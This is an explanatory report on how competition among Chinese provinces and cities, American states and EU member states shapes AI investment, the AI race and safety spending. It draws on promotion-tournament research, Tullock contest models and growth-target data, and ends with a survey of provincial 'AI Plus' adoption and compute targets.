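# How competition between local governments affects the AI race and investment in AI safety

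## What local governments compete for in China, the United States and the European Union

Governments below the top level of a political system often compete for investment, jobs, revenue or the favour of their superiors. This is usually called subnational competition, and it now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese provinces and cities offer AI companies land, cheap power and public money. American states offer tax breaks to firms that build data centres, the large computer halls on which AI runs. Member states of the European Union (EU) also compete for companies and computing sites. They are sovereign countries, so "subnational" fits them only loosely, but they compete within one market and under common rules.

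How much competition between local governments matters for AI as a whole depends on whether it speeds up AI development and whether it weakens companies' and governments' efforts to prevent harm. It could do one without the other. For example, a city could spend heavily on data centers that stand empty, which would not speed up AI development, while its officials overlook the risks posed by the companies they have worked to attract.

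### Chinese provinces, cities and counties

China is a unitary state with five tiers of government. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) counts 31 provincial-level units below the central government, 333 prefectures (mostly cities with their surrounding countryside), 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships. Townships mainly carry out orders, while counties and the levels above them make significant policy. Four of the provincial-level units are cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing).

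Each tier has an administrative head, such as a governor or mayor, and a Communist Party secretary, who ranks higher. Voters choose neither. Superiors assess local officials' performance in detail every year, according to a summary from IGI Global, an academic publisher. The Party's Organization Department runs the appointment system. According to Asia Society's *Provincial Leaders* (2024), the central department vets governors, vice governors and the members of each province's Party standing committee, while that committee decides on the officials whom the province manages. Mayors who want promotion therefore try to satisfy provincial leaders, and governors try to satisfy central leaders in Beijing.

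Local officials in China compete for promotion, and the reward can be large because provincial office serves as a testing ground for national leaders. Since 2007, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, has consistently included the leaders of Beijing, Chongqing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Tianjin and Xinjiang. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) judge in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* that promotion still depends closely on visible economic activity, although President Xi Jinping has added broader criteria.

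Local officials in China can compete because the central government leaves many decisions to them. It alone handles foreign affairs and defence, but it shares most other fields, including economic development, with local governments. Luo and colleagues traced 115,679 distinct policies from 2004 to 2020 and found that 82% of those in local governments' portfolios had begun as local initiatives. The central government may veto a new local policy, endorse it for trials elsewhere or make it national policy, but often it does nothing. Local governments have had less freedom since 2013, as the share of policies handed down from above has risen by 40%. Most central directives still let them decide whether and when to take part.

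AI policy has followed the same pattern. China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in 2017, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and many provinces then wrote their own. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds that local governments steer AI firms mostly with subsidies, tax breaks and grants, and seldom with restrictions.

Land is probably the oldest of their tools. DiPippo and colleagues report an International Monetary Fund estimate based on about 1.6 million land sales between 2010 and 2023. Manufacturers paid roughly two-thirds less than other buyers did for plots sold at about the same time and within a kilometre of each other. The estimate concerns factories, not AI companies, but it suggests how much a local government can give away. Local governments offer these discounts partly because their revenue from value-added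 tax and corporate income tax grows with industrial activity.

Much of this land lies in industrial parks and development zones, of which China has 2,543 at national and provincial level alone. Some provinces can also lower electricity costs for chosen users. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have done so for data centres that run on Chinese AI chips, which need more energy than foreign ones. Local development and reform commissions, which plan and approve investment projects, still answer mainly to the local government rather than to a national chain of command.

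Local governments also own enterprises and finance guidance funds, which buy shares in young companies. Cheng and Lim find that the state usually holds only a minority stake in an AI firm. The founders keep running the business, while the state exerts influence through board seats and preferred shares. Guidance funds have become more important as cash has run short, with direct subsidies and tax breaks levelling off or falling since about 2022.

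Local governments also compete for talent. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of Chinese AI policy in 2017 and 2018, identifies this competition between cities as a main feature of the system, with new policies from second-tier cities especially prominent.

*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* also records that the State Council had by then selected 17 national innovation demonstration zones for favourable treatment, so a city could hope to gain central government support as well as engineers. In July 2025, Xi complained at a conference on urban policy that officials proposing projects kept naming the same few things, including AI and computing power. DiPippo and colleagues quote him asking whether every province should be doing this.

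### American states

A US president cannot promote or dismiss a governor. *State & Local Government*, an archived civics guide from the Obama White House, explains that voters in every state elect the governor directly, and that elected legislatures make state law, approve the budget and start tax bills. Under the Tenth Amendment to the Constitution, powers not granted to the federal government stay with the states and the people. Cities and counties, however, hold only the powers their state has granted them.

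American governors compete for a larger tax base and for votes. A new data centre brings construction work and taxable property, and a governor can take credit for both at the next election. Voters who dislike the project can also vote against the governor, a risk that Chinese mayors do not face in the same form.

Luo and colleagues draw a related contrast in how rivalry stops good ideas from spreading. The obstacle is party politics in the United States and competition between officials in China, where an official may be reluctant to copy a policy if its success would help a rival for the same post.

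American states also have more freedom to make law than Chinese localities do. They can pass their own statutes on a wide range of subjects, including AI safety, where federal law allows, so they can use rules as well as money to attract companies. Chinese provinces have legislatures too, and Asia Society lists work on local regulations among their duties, but China is a unitary state and the central authorities can overrule them. A Chinese prefecture can issue binding policy documents, but these cannot override directives from above.

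### EU member states

EU countries, by contrast, are full states that have handed some of their powers to the Union. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves all other powers with the member states. Taxation remains largely national. According to the European Union's *Tax* page, the EU neither collects taxes nor sets the rates, but it oversees national tax rules in some areas, partly to stop firms in one country from gaining an unfair advantage.

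Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits, with exceptions, public aid that favours particular firms and distorts competition in trade between member states. Article 108 makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for reviewing such aid. American states face no comparable federal review when they outbid one another with subsidies. China has a system for reviewing whether local measures are fair to competitors, but local officials still control much of its enforcement.

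The EU has also adopted a common law on AI, the AI Act. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, notes that the Act is usually described as "horizontal", meaning that one law covers many uses of the technology, whereas China has tended to write separate rules for separate applications. No member state can exempt a company from the Act as a favour. National governments can still compete with money, sites and taxes, and to some extent through how their own authorities apply the common rules.

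Their leaders want jobs, revenue and votes, as governors do, but they also want national standing. A government may value a domestic AI company or a large computing site as proof that its country matters in AI, and as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers, even when the tax revenue would not justify the cost.

### The AI race and safety investment

In an AI race, developers or countries gain by being ahead of one another, so they have a reason to hurry. In politics, the phrase usually refers to the United States and China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from Washington, including Senator Ted Cruz's argument that America should beat China by out-innovating it rather than by burdening developers with European-style regulation.

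Hurry endangers safety because testing takes time and staff. A developer that expects a rival to skip testing starts to see careful work as a way to lose, and a government may reason similarly about its rules. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of such a race to the bottom in both safety practices and regulation. They worry most about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, because people might lose control of the even more capable systems that could follow. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to such systems. The race thus depends partly on what each side believes the other is doing, and that belief can do damage even if it is wrong.

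A city that bids for an AI company wants the company inside its borders, but may care very little how soon the company finishes a model. Competition between local governments speeds up the AI race only if it gives developers something that helps them work faster or removes something that was slowing them down.

Safety investment means money, staff, testing and enforcement devoted to preventing harm from AI systems. Examples include a company paying people to look for dangerous abilities in a model before release, and a government funding an evaluation institute or hiring inspectors. Laws matter here to the extent that they change what people do, so a strict statute that nobody enforces may add very little. If a company doubles its safety staff while its development spending grows tenfold, its safety investment rises in absolute terms but falls relative to development. Which measure matters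 depends on whether the risks grow with development spending.

### Three meanings of "faster"

People who say that a policy speeds up AI may mean wider adoption by firms, hospitals and offices; more compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models; or faster progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

Many local policies aim to increase AI adoption. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) identifies 3,231 policies with AI-related keywords that Chinese provincial governments issued between 2011 and 2020. Many local governments offered cash or tax relief to businesses that adopted AI. The study uses these policies to help estimate how AI affects start-ups, on the grounds that firms often could not foresee the incentives. This makes the policies useful evidence about adoption, but not about how quickly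 the best models improved.

Chinese AI policy distinguishes between two aims, breakthroughs at the frontier and diffusion through the economy, which the leadership expects to reinforce each other (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). Beijing and other provinces began to include AGI in local initiatives in 2020. The Beijing city government has since issued a document on general-purpose AI, in 2023, and another on computing infrastructure for 2024 to 2027 (both cited in Cheng and Lim).

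The things local governments compete for can reinforce each other, but the links are weak. If a city pays half the cost of a local factory's subscription to an AI service, for example, adoption rises at once but the model behind the service does not change. The model's developer earns a little more and may spend the money on research, but it receives hardly any of the subsidy if the factory bought from a reseller or uses a free model.

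A new computing hall adds to a province's nominal computing capacity, but it helps a frontier developer only if the developer can rent suitable chips there that are connected closely enough to work together on one large training run. The hall might instead be used to store video or answer routine queries, which could support AI adoption, or it might sit idle. Frontier progress can also happen without any action by a local government, if a laboratory finds a better training method for chips it already owns.

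### Moving an activity and adding to it

A local government can win a project without increasing the country's total investment. Suppose that a company has decided to build a 100-megawatt data centre and that two provinces want it. If one wins by offering cheap land, the country still gets the same 100 megawatts, so the offer has only relocated the project. If the cheap land persuades the company to build 120 megawatts, the extra 20 are an addition. Bringing the project forward by a year also adds capacity for that year.

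The national programme "East Data, West Computing" shows how hard it can be to distinguish moving computing capacity from adding to it. The central government launched it in 2022 with the declared purpose of shifting computing from China's crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and power, and Yu lists hubs in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. But lower costs may also lead companies to build more than they would have built in the east. Separating the two effects requires an estimate of what companies would have built, and where, without the programme, so a count of new data halls in Gansu is not enough.

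Whether recruiting an engineer adds to the supply of talent also depends on whether one counts by city, by country or worldwide. An engineer who moves to Hefei from Shanghai adds nothing to China's supply, while one who moves there from California increases it. That increase may matter a good deal for a race between China and the United States, but the number of engineers in the world stays the same.

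Competition between local governments can weaken AI safety rules without any company moving. A legislature might drop a testing requirement because a company has threatened to leave, even if the company never meant to go. A search for companies that have left would miss such cases.

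## How promotion contests reward local officials in China

A Chinese mayor who wants a higher post has to outdo other mayors, because superiors compare officials of the same rank and promote those who perform best. Economists call this a promotion tournament. If superiors give credit for AI projects, a mayor has a reason to pursue them even when the city gains little.

The theory began with pay inside firms. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, examined wages that depend on a worker's rank rather than on the amount produced. In the basic model, two workers compete for a high wage and a low one, and each worker's output depends on both effort and luck. The margin of victory does not affect wages, so the incentive to work is the gap between the two wages. Each worker adds effort until the burden of working slightly harder equals the expected gain,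 which is the wage gap multiplied by the extra chance of winning. Workers therefore try harder when the gap is wider, and less hard when luck matters more, because effort is then less likely to decide who wins. If workers do not mind risk, a well-chosen wage gap produces the same effort as well-designed pay based on output.

Ranking officials also saves their superiors from working out exactly what each official contributed. A national recession, for instance, lowers growth in every province but doesn't necessarily change which province comes first.

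The economist Zhou Li-An applied the idea of promotion contests to Chinese officials. *Officials Promotion Tournament in China* (2015) summarises his argument that such contests require superiors to control appointments and have an objective measure of results that they can compare across places. The contestants must also be able to influence those results and find it hard to collude. In his book *转型中的地方政府* ("Local Governments in Transition"), Zhou argues that China suits such contests unusually well. Officials competed mainly by showing political loyalty under Mao Zedong, but the contest shifted to economic performance under Deng Xiaoping. Zhou links China's economic take-off to that change.

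Most of these contests take place within a single province, because provinces have appointed city leaders since 1984, as Fang, Li and Wu (2022) explain in *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism*. A city's Party secretary therefore competes mainly with the secretaries of neighbouring cities. According to Yi's *Political Structure and Balance of Power*, about 10,000 officials hold full prefectural rank, the rank of an ordinary city's secretary or mayor, while only about 2,000 hold the rank above.

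### How much effort a contest draws out

A Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, puts this competition into a simple formula. An official's chance of winning equals that official's effort divided by everyone's total effort. Suppose that n officials compete for one post, that the post is worth V to each of them, and that one unit of effort costs one unit of V. If an official exerts effort e and the rivals together exert S, the official's expected gain is

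V × e/(e + S) − e.

It pays to add effort until one more unit raises the expected prize by exactly one unit. Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives

V × S/(e + S)² = 1.

If the officials are all alike, they choose the same effort, so S = (n − 1)e and e + S = ne. Substituting these into the condition gives V(n − 1)e/(n²e²) = 1, and therefore

e = V(n − 1)/n².

Multiplying by n gives the total effort, V(n − 1)/n.

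| Officials competing | Each official's chance | Effort by each | Effort by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| 10 | 10% | 0.09V | 0.90V |
| 31 | 3.2% | 0.03V | 0.97V |

Each official tries less hard as the number of contestants grows, because one person's effort makes less difference to the result. But total effort keeps rising towards V, the value of the post to the winner. With 31 contestants, the number of provincial-level units in China, total effort nearly equals V. The row for ten contestants is closer to an ordinary contest between cities, since China has about 12 prefectures for each province that is not itself a city.

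The formula assumes that officials bear the full cost of their effort. But much of what a mayor puts into the contest is public money and land, which cost the mayor little personally. If officials bear only a tenth of the cost, the formula gives ten times the effort, and total spending can far exceed the value of the post.

Officials may also overrate themselves. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), every player overestimates the effect of their own effort by a factor λ. More overconfidence reduces effort only once λ exceeds n − 1, which would be extreme in a large contest. In the simple contest above, each player's effort becomes Vλ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)². If each of 31 officials thinks their effort counts double, each exerts about 0.06V, for a total of about 1.8V, which is more than the post is worth.

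Some evidence from China fits the prediction that officials try harder when they have fewer rivals. *Bureaucrat promotion land expropriation and economic performance* (2021) compared Party secretaries who had larger and smaller groups of competitors. Where the group was smaller by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread), residents were 14% more likely to lose land to expropriation. Local governments can resell the rights to this land to developers, which raises revenue, investment and the growth figures. These areas also had faster growth in construction employment and looked brighter at night in satellite images. Officials' efforts to win promotion can therefore harm residents, and many of the expropriations were illegal.

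An official can also win promotion by holding a rival back. Fang and colleagues studied pairs of Chinese cities and found that a city government awarded fewer contracts to firms from the other city when the two mayors had similar chances of promotion. Local firms, especially state-owned ones, also invested less in the rival's city. The bias was weaker between leaders with political connections to each other and stronger near the end of their terms. The same motive could lead a city to buy AI from a local company even when a company from a rival's city is better.

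### Does growth win promotion?

*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), the best-known test of the theory in China, compares the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 with their provinces' economic performance. Leaders whose provinces performed better were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's time in office mattered more than performance in any single year, as one would expect if superiors were trying to discount luck.

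Other researchers soon disputed the finding. According to *Officials Promotion Tournament in China*, Tao Ran and colleagues (2010) re-estimated the relationship for 1980–1995 and 1979–2002 and found no tournament. They also doubted that China met Zhou's conditions, partly because officials inflated growth figures and superiors sent some officials to a post to train them rather than test them. In *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, Landry followed the mayors of all prefecture-level cities from 1990 to 2000 and found that economic performance had little effect on whether they were promoted or lost office.

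*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) examined how members of the Party's Central Committee were ranked. Factional ties to top leaders played a substantial part, as did education and the revenue that a province collected. The study found no evidence that strong economic growth brought higher rank.

Political ties and economic growth can reinforce each other in promotion decisions. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, studied provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if the leader had worked in the same branch of the Party or government at the same time as one of the country's top seven or nine Party officials. Growth helped the careers of connected leaders more than those of other leaders. One possible reason is that top leaders want subordinates who are both capable and loyal.

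Rank also seems to matter. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) found that performance counts for more in promotions at lower levels of government than at higher ones, which would help explain why studies of national and provincial elites often find weak effects. *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (Pang, Keng and Zhang, 2023) suggests that junior officials still have to prove their competence, whereas superiors already know what senior officials can do. If so, the contest has the most influence on the county and city leaders who allocate land and run industrial parks.

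Yi similarly found that in ordinary prefecture-level cities, secretaries whose cities grew faster had better chances of promotion. But Yi also found signs that secretaries inflated their growth figures before their last chance at promotion. Mayors had less reason to do so, because many of them expected to become secretary of the same city, where they would presumably have had to improve on their own inflated figures. Superiors who reward reported growth may therefore be partly rewarding false statistics.

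Pang and colleagues argue that even if good performance helps officials rise, this does not show that competition makes them perform. Officials can also cultivate personal ties, pledge political allegiance or pay bribes, and those who run places with few resources often prefer these routes to competing on growth, where they expect to lose. Pang and colleagues therefore used city budgets from 2000 to 2006 and local government borrowing from 2006 to 2015 to test directly whether Party secretaries behaved differently depending on how stiff the competition was or how good their own chances of promotion were. They found no significant effect. They also report that when Michael Wiebe repeated some of the published tests of the tournament theory, he often got different results.

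Economic growth probably helps city and county leaders win promotion, but it is one consideration among several. Its effect on the promotion of provincial leaders is in serious doubt.

### Visible projects

Recent work suggests that promotion contests affect what local governments build more than how fast their economies grow. In *Career Incentives, Land Allocation, and Local Government Debt*, Lu and Zhang (2026) study city party secretaries who suddenly had less need to compete because a newly appointed provincial leader shared their birthplace. Chinese officials are expected to favour people from their hometown. The secretaries were already in office and had no say in the appointment, so the change in their incentives was close to random.

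Among secretaries without such a tie, growth one standard deviation faster (about 7 percentage points a year) raised the chance of promotion by 12.7 percentage points, a large effect given that 35% of them were promoted. Growth made no detectable difference for secretaries with a tie.

Secretaries with a tie moved six to seven percentage points of their cities' planned land supply from industrial to residential use, and residential land prices fell by about 19%. Foreign investment and industrial employment fell over the next two years, and local government debt was about 28% lower in the year after the tie formed than it would otherwise have been. But total land supply, total investment and infrastructure spending did not change detectably, and output held steady as construction grew. Lu and Zhang also reassigned the provincial leaders' birthplaces at random 500 times, and none of these runs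 reproduced the results for land, prices or debt.

Lu and Zhang conclude that promotion pressure steers officials towards activity that a superior can see and credit to them, such as factories and foreign investment. They do not measure productivity, and they cannot fully rule out that the new provincial leader favoured the city in other ways. Their work may still explain part of Pang and colleagues' negative result, since a test based on budgets and borrowing would miss a change in how officials allocate land. The two studies conflict on debt, but Lu and Zhang's debt estimate is less secure than their other main findings because it rests on 359 yearly observations from cities whose financing companies had disclosed their accounts.

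Such a contest favours projects like AI parks and computing halls. Visiting superiors can walk through them, and their cost enters the investment figures during construction. A better method for training models, developed in a company's existing office, gives a mayor much less to show, though it may do more for progress at the frontier. Lu and Zhang use data that end in 2015 and do not cover AI, but they cite earlier research which found that Chinese cities spent more on roads, bridges and landscaping, and less on underground infrastructure, when their leaders were eligible for promotion.

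### Credit for carrying out central policy

After Xi Jinping became Party leader in late 2012, superiors began to reward a different kind of performance. Luo and colleagues scored the leaders of Chinese prefectures on how early they adopted new policies and how widely those policies later spread. If 100 prefectures eventually adopted a policy, the leader of the first scored 100 and the leader of the tenth scored 10. The researchers used scores for policies that began locally to measure innovation, and separate scores for policies that began in Beijing to measure compliance. They then compared leaders who were promoted at the end of their terms with leaders who were not.

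Before 2013, a leader who was one standard deviation higher on innovation was 8.2% more likely to be promoted, while compliance did not predict promotion. After 2013, innovation no longer predicted promotion, but a leader who was one standard deviation higher on compliance was 7.8% more likely to be promoted. These are correlations, but they remain after controlling for local growth and the officials' age and education. Growth still predicted promotion up to 2020, though less strongly in the later years.

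Chen (2025), in *The Effect of Political Turnover on Over-Investment in State-owned Firms*, used more than 300,000 yearly observations of firms to estimate how much they invested beyond what their circumstances justified. Excess investment by state-owned firms rose by 1% in the year after a city got a new Party secretary, apparently because new secretaries wanted quick growth. The effect was no longer statistically significant after 2012.

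Xi also made it easier for local officials to see which policies mattered most. In 2013 he created and chaired a central leading group on reform, which could bypass the State Council, and groups for other fields followed. Luo and colleagues argue that such a group signals Xi's personal support, so compliance in its field becomes a test of loyalty. They examined six groups and found that policymaking was generally becoming more local before a group was created and more centralised afterwards. Across all fields, a central policy issued before 2013 reached about ten prefectures within three years, while later ones reached nearly three times as many.

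An official may therefore pursue AI because the central government wants it, even when another investment would do more for the local economy. For example, a Party secretary might have to choose between spending money on an AI park and spending it on modernising the city's furniture factories, which would add slightly more to local output. If superiors reward only growth, the secretary will choose the factories. But the State Council made AI a national priority in its 2017 plan, so the park also earns the secretary credit for compliance, which may be enough to change the decision. If the park later turns out to be half empty, the secretary may well have moved to another post by then.

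A secretary could comply by publishing an AI plan and holding an opening ceremony, while spending very little. Luo and colleagues found that local policy documents resembled central ones about twice as closely after 2013, even when the researchers ignored generic slogans, but this similarity does not prove that cities spent money on the policies. The researchers also do not estimate the career reward for AI policies separately from the reward for other policies.

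Early adopters also score higher on the compliance measure, so a secretary who waits to see whether AI parks succeed elsewhere probably gives up some of the credit. Rival secretaries in the same province learn of the central priority at about the same time, so an official who wants to stand out has to move sooner, build something larger or promise faster growth.

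## How growth targets rise from one level of government to the next

China's central government publishes a growth target each March, and provinces, cities and counties set their own. No law requires officials to meet these targets, yet each level usually sets a higher target than the level above it, a pattern known as top-down amplification.

*Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses growth targets collected from government plans and annual reports. For 2010, the central government set a target of 8%, while the average province aimed for 10.3% and the average city for 12.6%. An economy growing by 8% a year doubles in nine years, while one growing by 12.6% doubles in less than six. In the three provinces for which the paper has county data, county targets were higher still on average.

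| Year | National target | Average provincial target | Average city target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 8.0% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| 2010 | 8.0% | 10.3% | 12.6% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 2015 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |

Excluding the four provincial-level cities, city targets averaged two to three percentage points above provincial ones in every year from 2004 to 2012. Li and colleagues say that provincial targets in five-year plans are 10 to 30% higher than the central target. For 2001–2005, for example, the central target was 7% and the provincial target was about 9%. But their own figures show a much larger gap for 2011–2015, when the central target was 7% and the provincial target was 10.7%.

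The gaps shrank after May 2014, when Xi Jinping called on the country to accept a "new normal" of slower growth and to give growth less weight when judging local leaders. In 2015, four provinces set targets below the national one, which no province had done since at least 1997. How much local officials raise targets therefore seems to depend on how much they think their superiors care about growth.

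### Why fewer contestants allow a higher target

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a three-level version of the Tullock contest, in which officials compete for promotion through effort that is a burden to them. The central leader first sets a target for the provinces. Provincial leaders see it and set targets for their cities, and city leaders then decide how hard to work. A city's growth depends on the product of all three leaders' efforts. One leader wins promotion in each contest.

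Superiors give each official competing for promotion a score that rises with growth, and an official's chance of promotion is that score divided by the total of all the officials' scores. In the simplest version, the score is a fixed number plus actual growth minus the target. Suppose the fixed number is 5 and every city grows by 10%. If the target is 8%, each city leader scores 7, and one more percentage point of growth raises a leader's score to 8, a gain of 14%. If the target is 10%, each leader scores 5, and the same extra point raises the score by 20%. A higher target therefore makes the chance of promotion more sensitive to growth, so city leaders work harder even if nobody punishes them for missing the target.

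A provincial leader can't raise the target without limit, because city leaders may give up. Let e be the percentage by which a score rises when growth rises by 1%. Suppose that k officials compete for a post worth V, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. When all the officials are alike, each works until the cost of that effort reaches

V × e(k − 1)/(2k²).

Each has one chance in k of winning, so the expected prize is V/k. Competing is worthwhile only if the prize at least covers the cost, which requires

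e ≤ 2k/(k − 1).

The superior does best by raising the target until e reaches this limit. Above the limit, officials start to choose at random between working very hard and not competing at all. Those who compete work harder than before, but so many drop out that average growth falls.

The limit is higher when there are fewer contestants, because each has a better chance of winning and will tolerate more pressure. The central leader has 31 provinces to motivate, while a province has 10 or 11 cities on average and a city has 8 or 9 counties. The last column of this table continues the example above, with growth of 10%.

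| Contestants | Highest workable e | Highest workable target |
|---|---|---|
| 31 provinces | 2.07 | 10.2% |
| 10 cities | 2.22 | 10.5% |
| 8 counties | 2.29 | 10.6% |

In this simple version of the model, targets rise from one level of government to the next, as they do in China, but only by a fraction of a percentage point. China's national and provincial targets in 2010 differed by more than two points. The number of contestants therefore explains why targets rise but little of how much they rise, though a different scoring rule could widen the model's gap.

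There is reasonably good evidence that growth targets are lower where more cities compete. Li and colleagues counted the "effective" cities in each province, meaning the largest ones that together produce 70% of its output. Provinces had six on average, and each additional one was associated with a five-year target about 0.13 percentage points lower. The link was weaker, and not statistically significant, when they counted all cities. It grew stronger when they used the number of cities in 1956 to rule out the possibility that fast growth had led provinces to create more cities.

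They also tested two other explanations. If local governments set high targets to win money from higher levels of government, those with higher targets should receive larger transfers, but they did not. If officials set high targets to show loyalty, setting a higher target should improve a city leader's chance of promotion, but the researchers found no sign of this.

A high target may also serve as a safety margin. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) point out in *Taming Cycles* that a city that aims for 8% and reaches 7% may still satisfy a province that expected 7%. Earlier research they cite found that the most ambitious targets were set by young leaders and by those close to retirement, for whom one more promotion could extend a career. The economist David Yang argues in a comment published with their paper that the motives for high targets remain largely unknown. He also reasons that missing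 a target must harm officials politically to some degree, since otherwise rivals would keep raising their targets.

### What local governments do when growth falls short

Chang and colleagues measured how local governments respond when growth falls below their own targets. They controlled for actual growth, so in effect they compared places that grew equally fast but had promised different amounts. For each percentage point by which growth fell short:

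- provinces increased infrastructure investment by about 0.4% of their economic output (GDP);
- cities increased land sales by about 0.07% of GDP;
- city government debt was higher by about 0.76% of GDP.

By these estimates, a city with a GDP of 500 billion yuan that misses its target by two percentage points would sell about 0.7 billion yuan more land and take on about 7.6 billion yuan more debt. Most of the debt is owed by financing vehicles, companies that local governments set up to borrow on their behalf. The estimated increase in debt is larger than the estimated increase in infrastructure spending, perhaps because cities also borrow to pay for subsidies and grants to firms.

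Local governments can act within the year because they keep infrastructure projects in reserve and can approve them faster when growth disappoints. Accounting rules let them count part of a project's value in GDP during construction. Provinces that hit their targets exactly increased infrastructure investment by about 1.25% of GDP more than the other estimates would predict, which suggests that some of them built just enough to reach the target.

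The comparison does not prove that the targets caused the spending. A leader who likes to build might both set a high target and borrow heavily. Kenneth Rogoff, another economist who commented on the paper, was convinced by its argument that the target system drives overbuilding, but thought later work could separate cause from effect more fully.

The costs add up because officials raise targets after a good year more readily than they lower them after a bad one. Between 2011 and 2019, as China's growth slowed, average city targets exceeded national growth by a cumulative 18.4 percentage points. Chang and colleagues multiply this by 0.76 and conclude that overambitious targets added local debt worth 14% of GDP. They consider the figure conservative because it leaves out any extra borrowing by cities that met their targets. But they also assume that cities borrowed the same way throughout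 the period, although the debt data begin only in 2015.

Growth also became a poorer guide to how firms and households were doing. From 2002 to 2008, each extra percentage point of provincial growth was associated with revenue growth about 1.8 points higher at listed companies and retail sales growth 0.9 points higher. Chang and colleagues found no reliable link with either from 2011 to 2019. The link between city growth and productivity also disappeared. False reporting may explain part of the change, since Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Tianjin admitted in 2017 and 2018 that they had inflated their figures. Chang and colleagues put more weight on falling returns on construction and on local government debt, which left less credit for private firms.

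Pressure to meet growth targets could lead a city to build data centers that no AI developer needs, even if the city has no AI target. The infrastructure measure in *Taming Cycles* includes information and computer services, along with electricity, transport and water, but the study gives no separate estimate for computing.

### Whether AI targets rise in the same way

China now also has national targets for AI. In August 2025, the State Council (2025) sent every provincial government its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan sets a target "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The devices include AI phones and computers, robots and connected cars. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The plan does not specify whether the percentages are of people, firms or devices.

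Some provincial governments have set comparable targets. Chongqing's city government (2025) published its own "AI Plus" plan in December, and GMT8 Press' *Fujian* (2025) reports that province's targets. The news portal Sina's survey of AI policies in all 31 provincial-level units, *盘点31省AI政策* (2026) ("Taking Stock of AI Policies in 31 Provinces"), lists Jiangsu's.

| Government | By 2026 | By 2027 | By 2030 |
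|---|---|---|---|
| National | – | over 70% | over 90% |
| Chongqing | over 70% | over 80% | – |
| Fujian | – | over 70% | over 90% |
| Jiangsu (AI use in industry) | – | over 70% | over 90% |

Chongqing has raised the national target, promising to reach 70% a year early and to exceed the national target by ten percentage points in 2027. Fujian has copied the national figures, and Jiangsu has applied the same percentages to a narrower field. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that provinces don't always aim higher. Copying would make sense for officials whose superiors reward compliance with central policy, as superiors have increasingly done since 2013.

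An adoption rate also leaves less room for amplification than a growth rate, because it can't exceed 100%. A province can therefore promise at most ten percentage points more than the 2030 target. It can still promise to reach the target sooner, as Chongqing has done, or add other kinds of targets.

Many provinces have added targets for the size of their AI industries. According to the Sina survey, Beijing wants its core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan within two years, Jiangsu also aims for more than 1 trillion, and Sichuan hopes to pass 400 billion by 2030. Others have set targets for AI devices. Shanghai's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案* ("Action Plan for the Smart Device Industry") (Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2025) sets a target of more than 300 billion yuan by 2027, with at least ten million AI computers and ten million AI phones. The trade newspaper *China Electronics News*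 (2026) reports targets for AI devices of more than 500 billion yuan in Zhejiang by 2027 and about 400 billion in Shandong in 2026.

It is hard to tell whether these figures raise a national target, because the goals of the "AI Plus" plan include no national figure in yuan. Provinces also define the industry differently. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) gives 2025 output of more than 637 billion yuan for Shanghai's larger AI companies, but just over 300 billion for Guangdong's "core" AI industry. Xinhua also notes that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all aim for "global AI competitiveness" in their plans for 2026–2030, but this goal is not numerical.

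Targets for compute vary just as widely. Guizhou is aiming for 180 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations per second) in 2026, according to the Sina survey. Hunan is aiming for 5.25 EFLOPS by 2027, according to Taibo's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025). Hunan's goal is small compared with the 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity that Xinhua reports for the whole country in June 2026.

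No study has measured whether AI targets rise from one level of government to the next, or whether meeting them helps an official win promotion. The "AI Plus" plan calls for better ways to evaluate AI models, open-source work and state investment in AI, but it does not reward or penalize local officials for meeting or missing its adoption targets. Provinces may still include such targets in their annual reviews of city leaders. A proper test would use the same definitions to compare the plans of all 31 provincial-level units with those of their cities, and follow the careers of the officials responsible.

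The analogy with growth targets also depends on measurement. Superiors can rank cities by GDP because cities calculate it under common rules, though some cheat. An AI penetration rate is much less useful for comparing cities if it has no agreed definition. A mayor could raise the rate by counting every new phone with an AI assistant, which would cost the city almost nothing and do little for the local economy.

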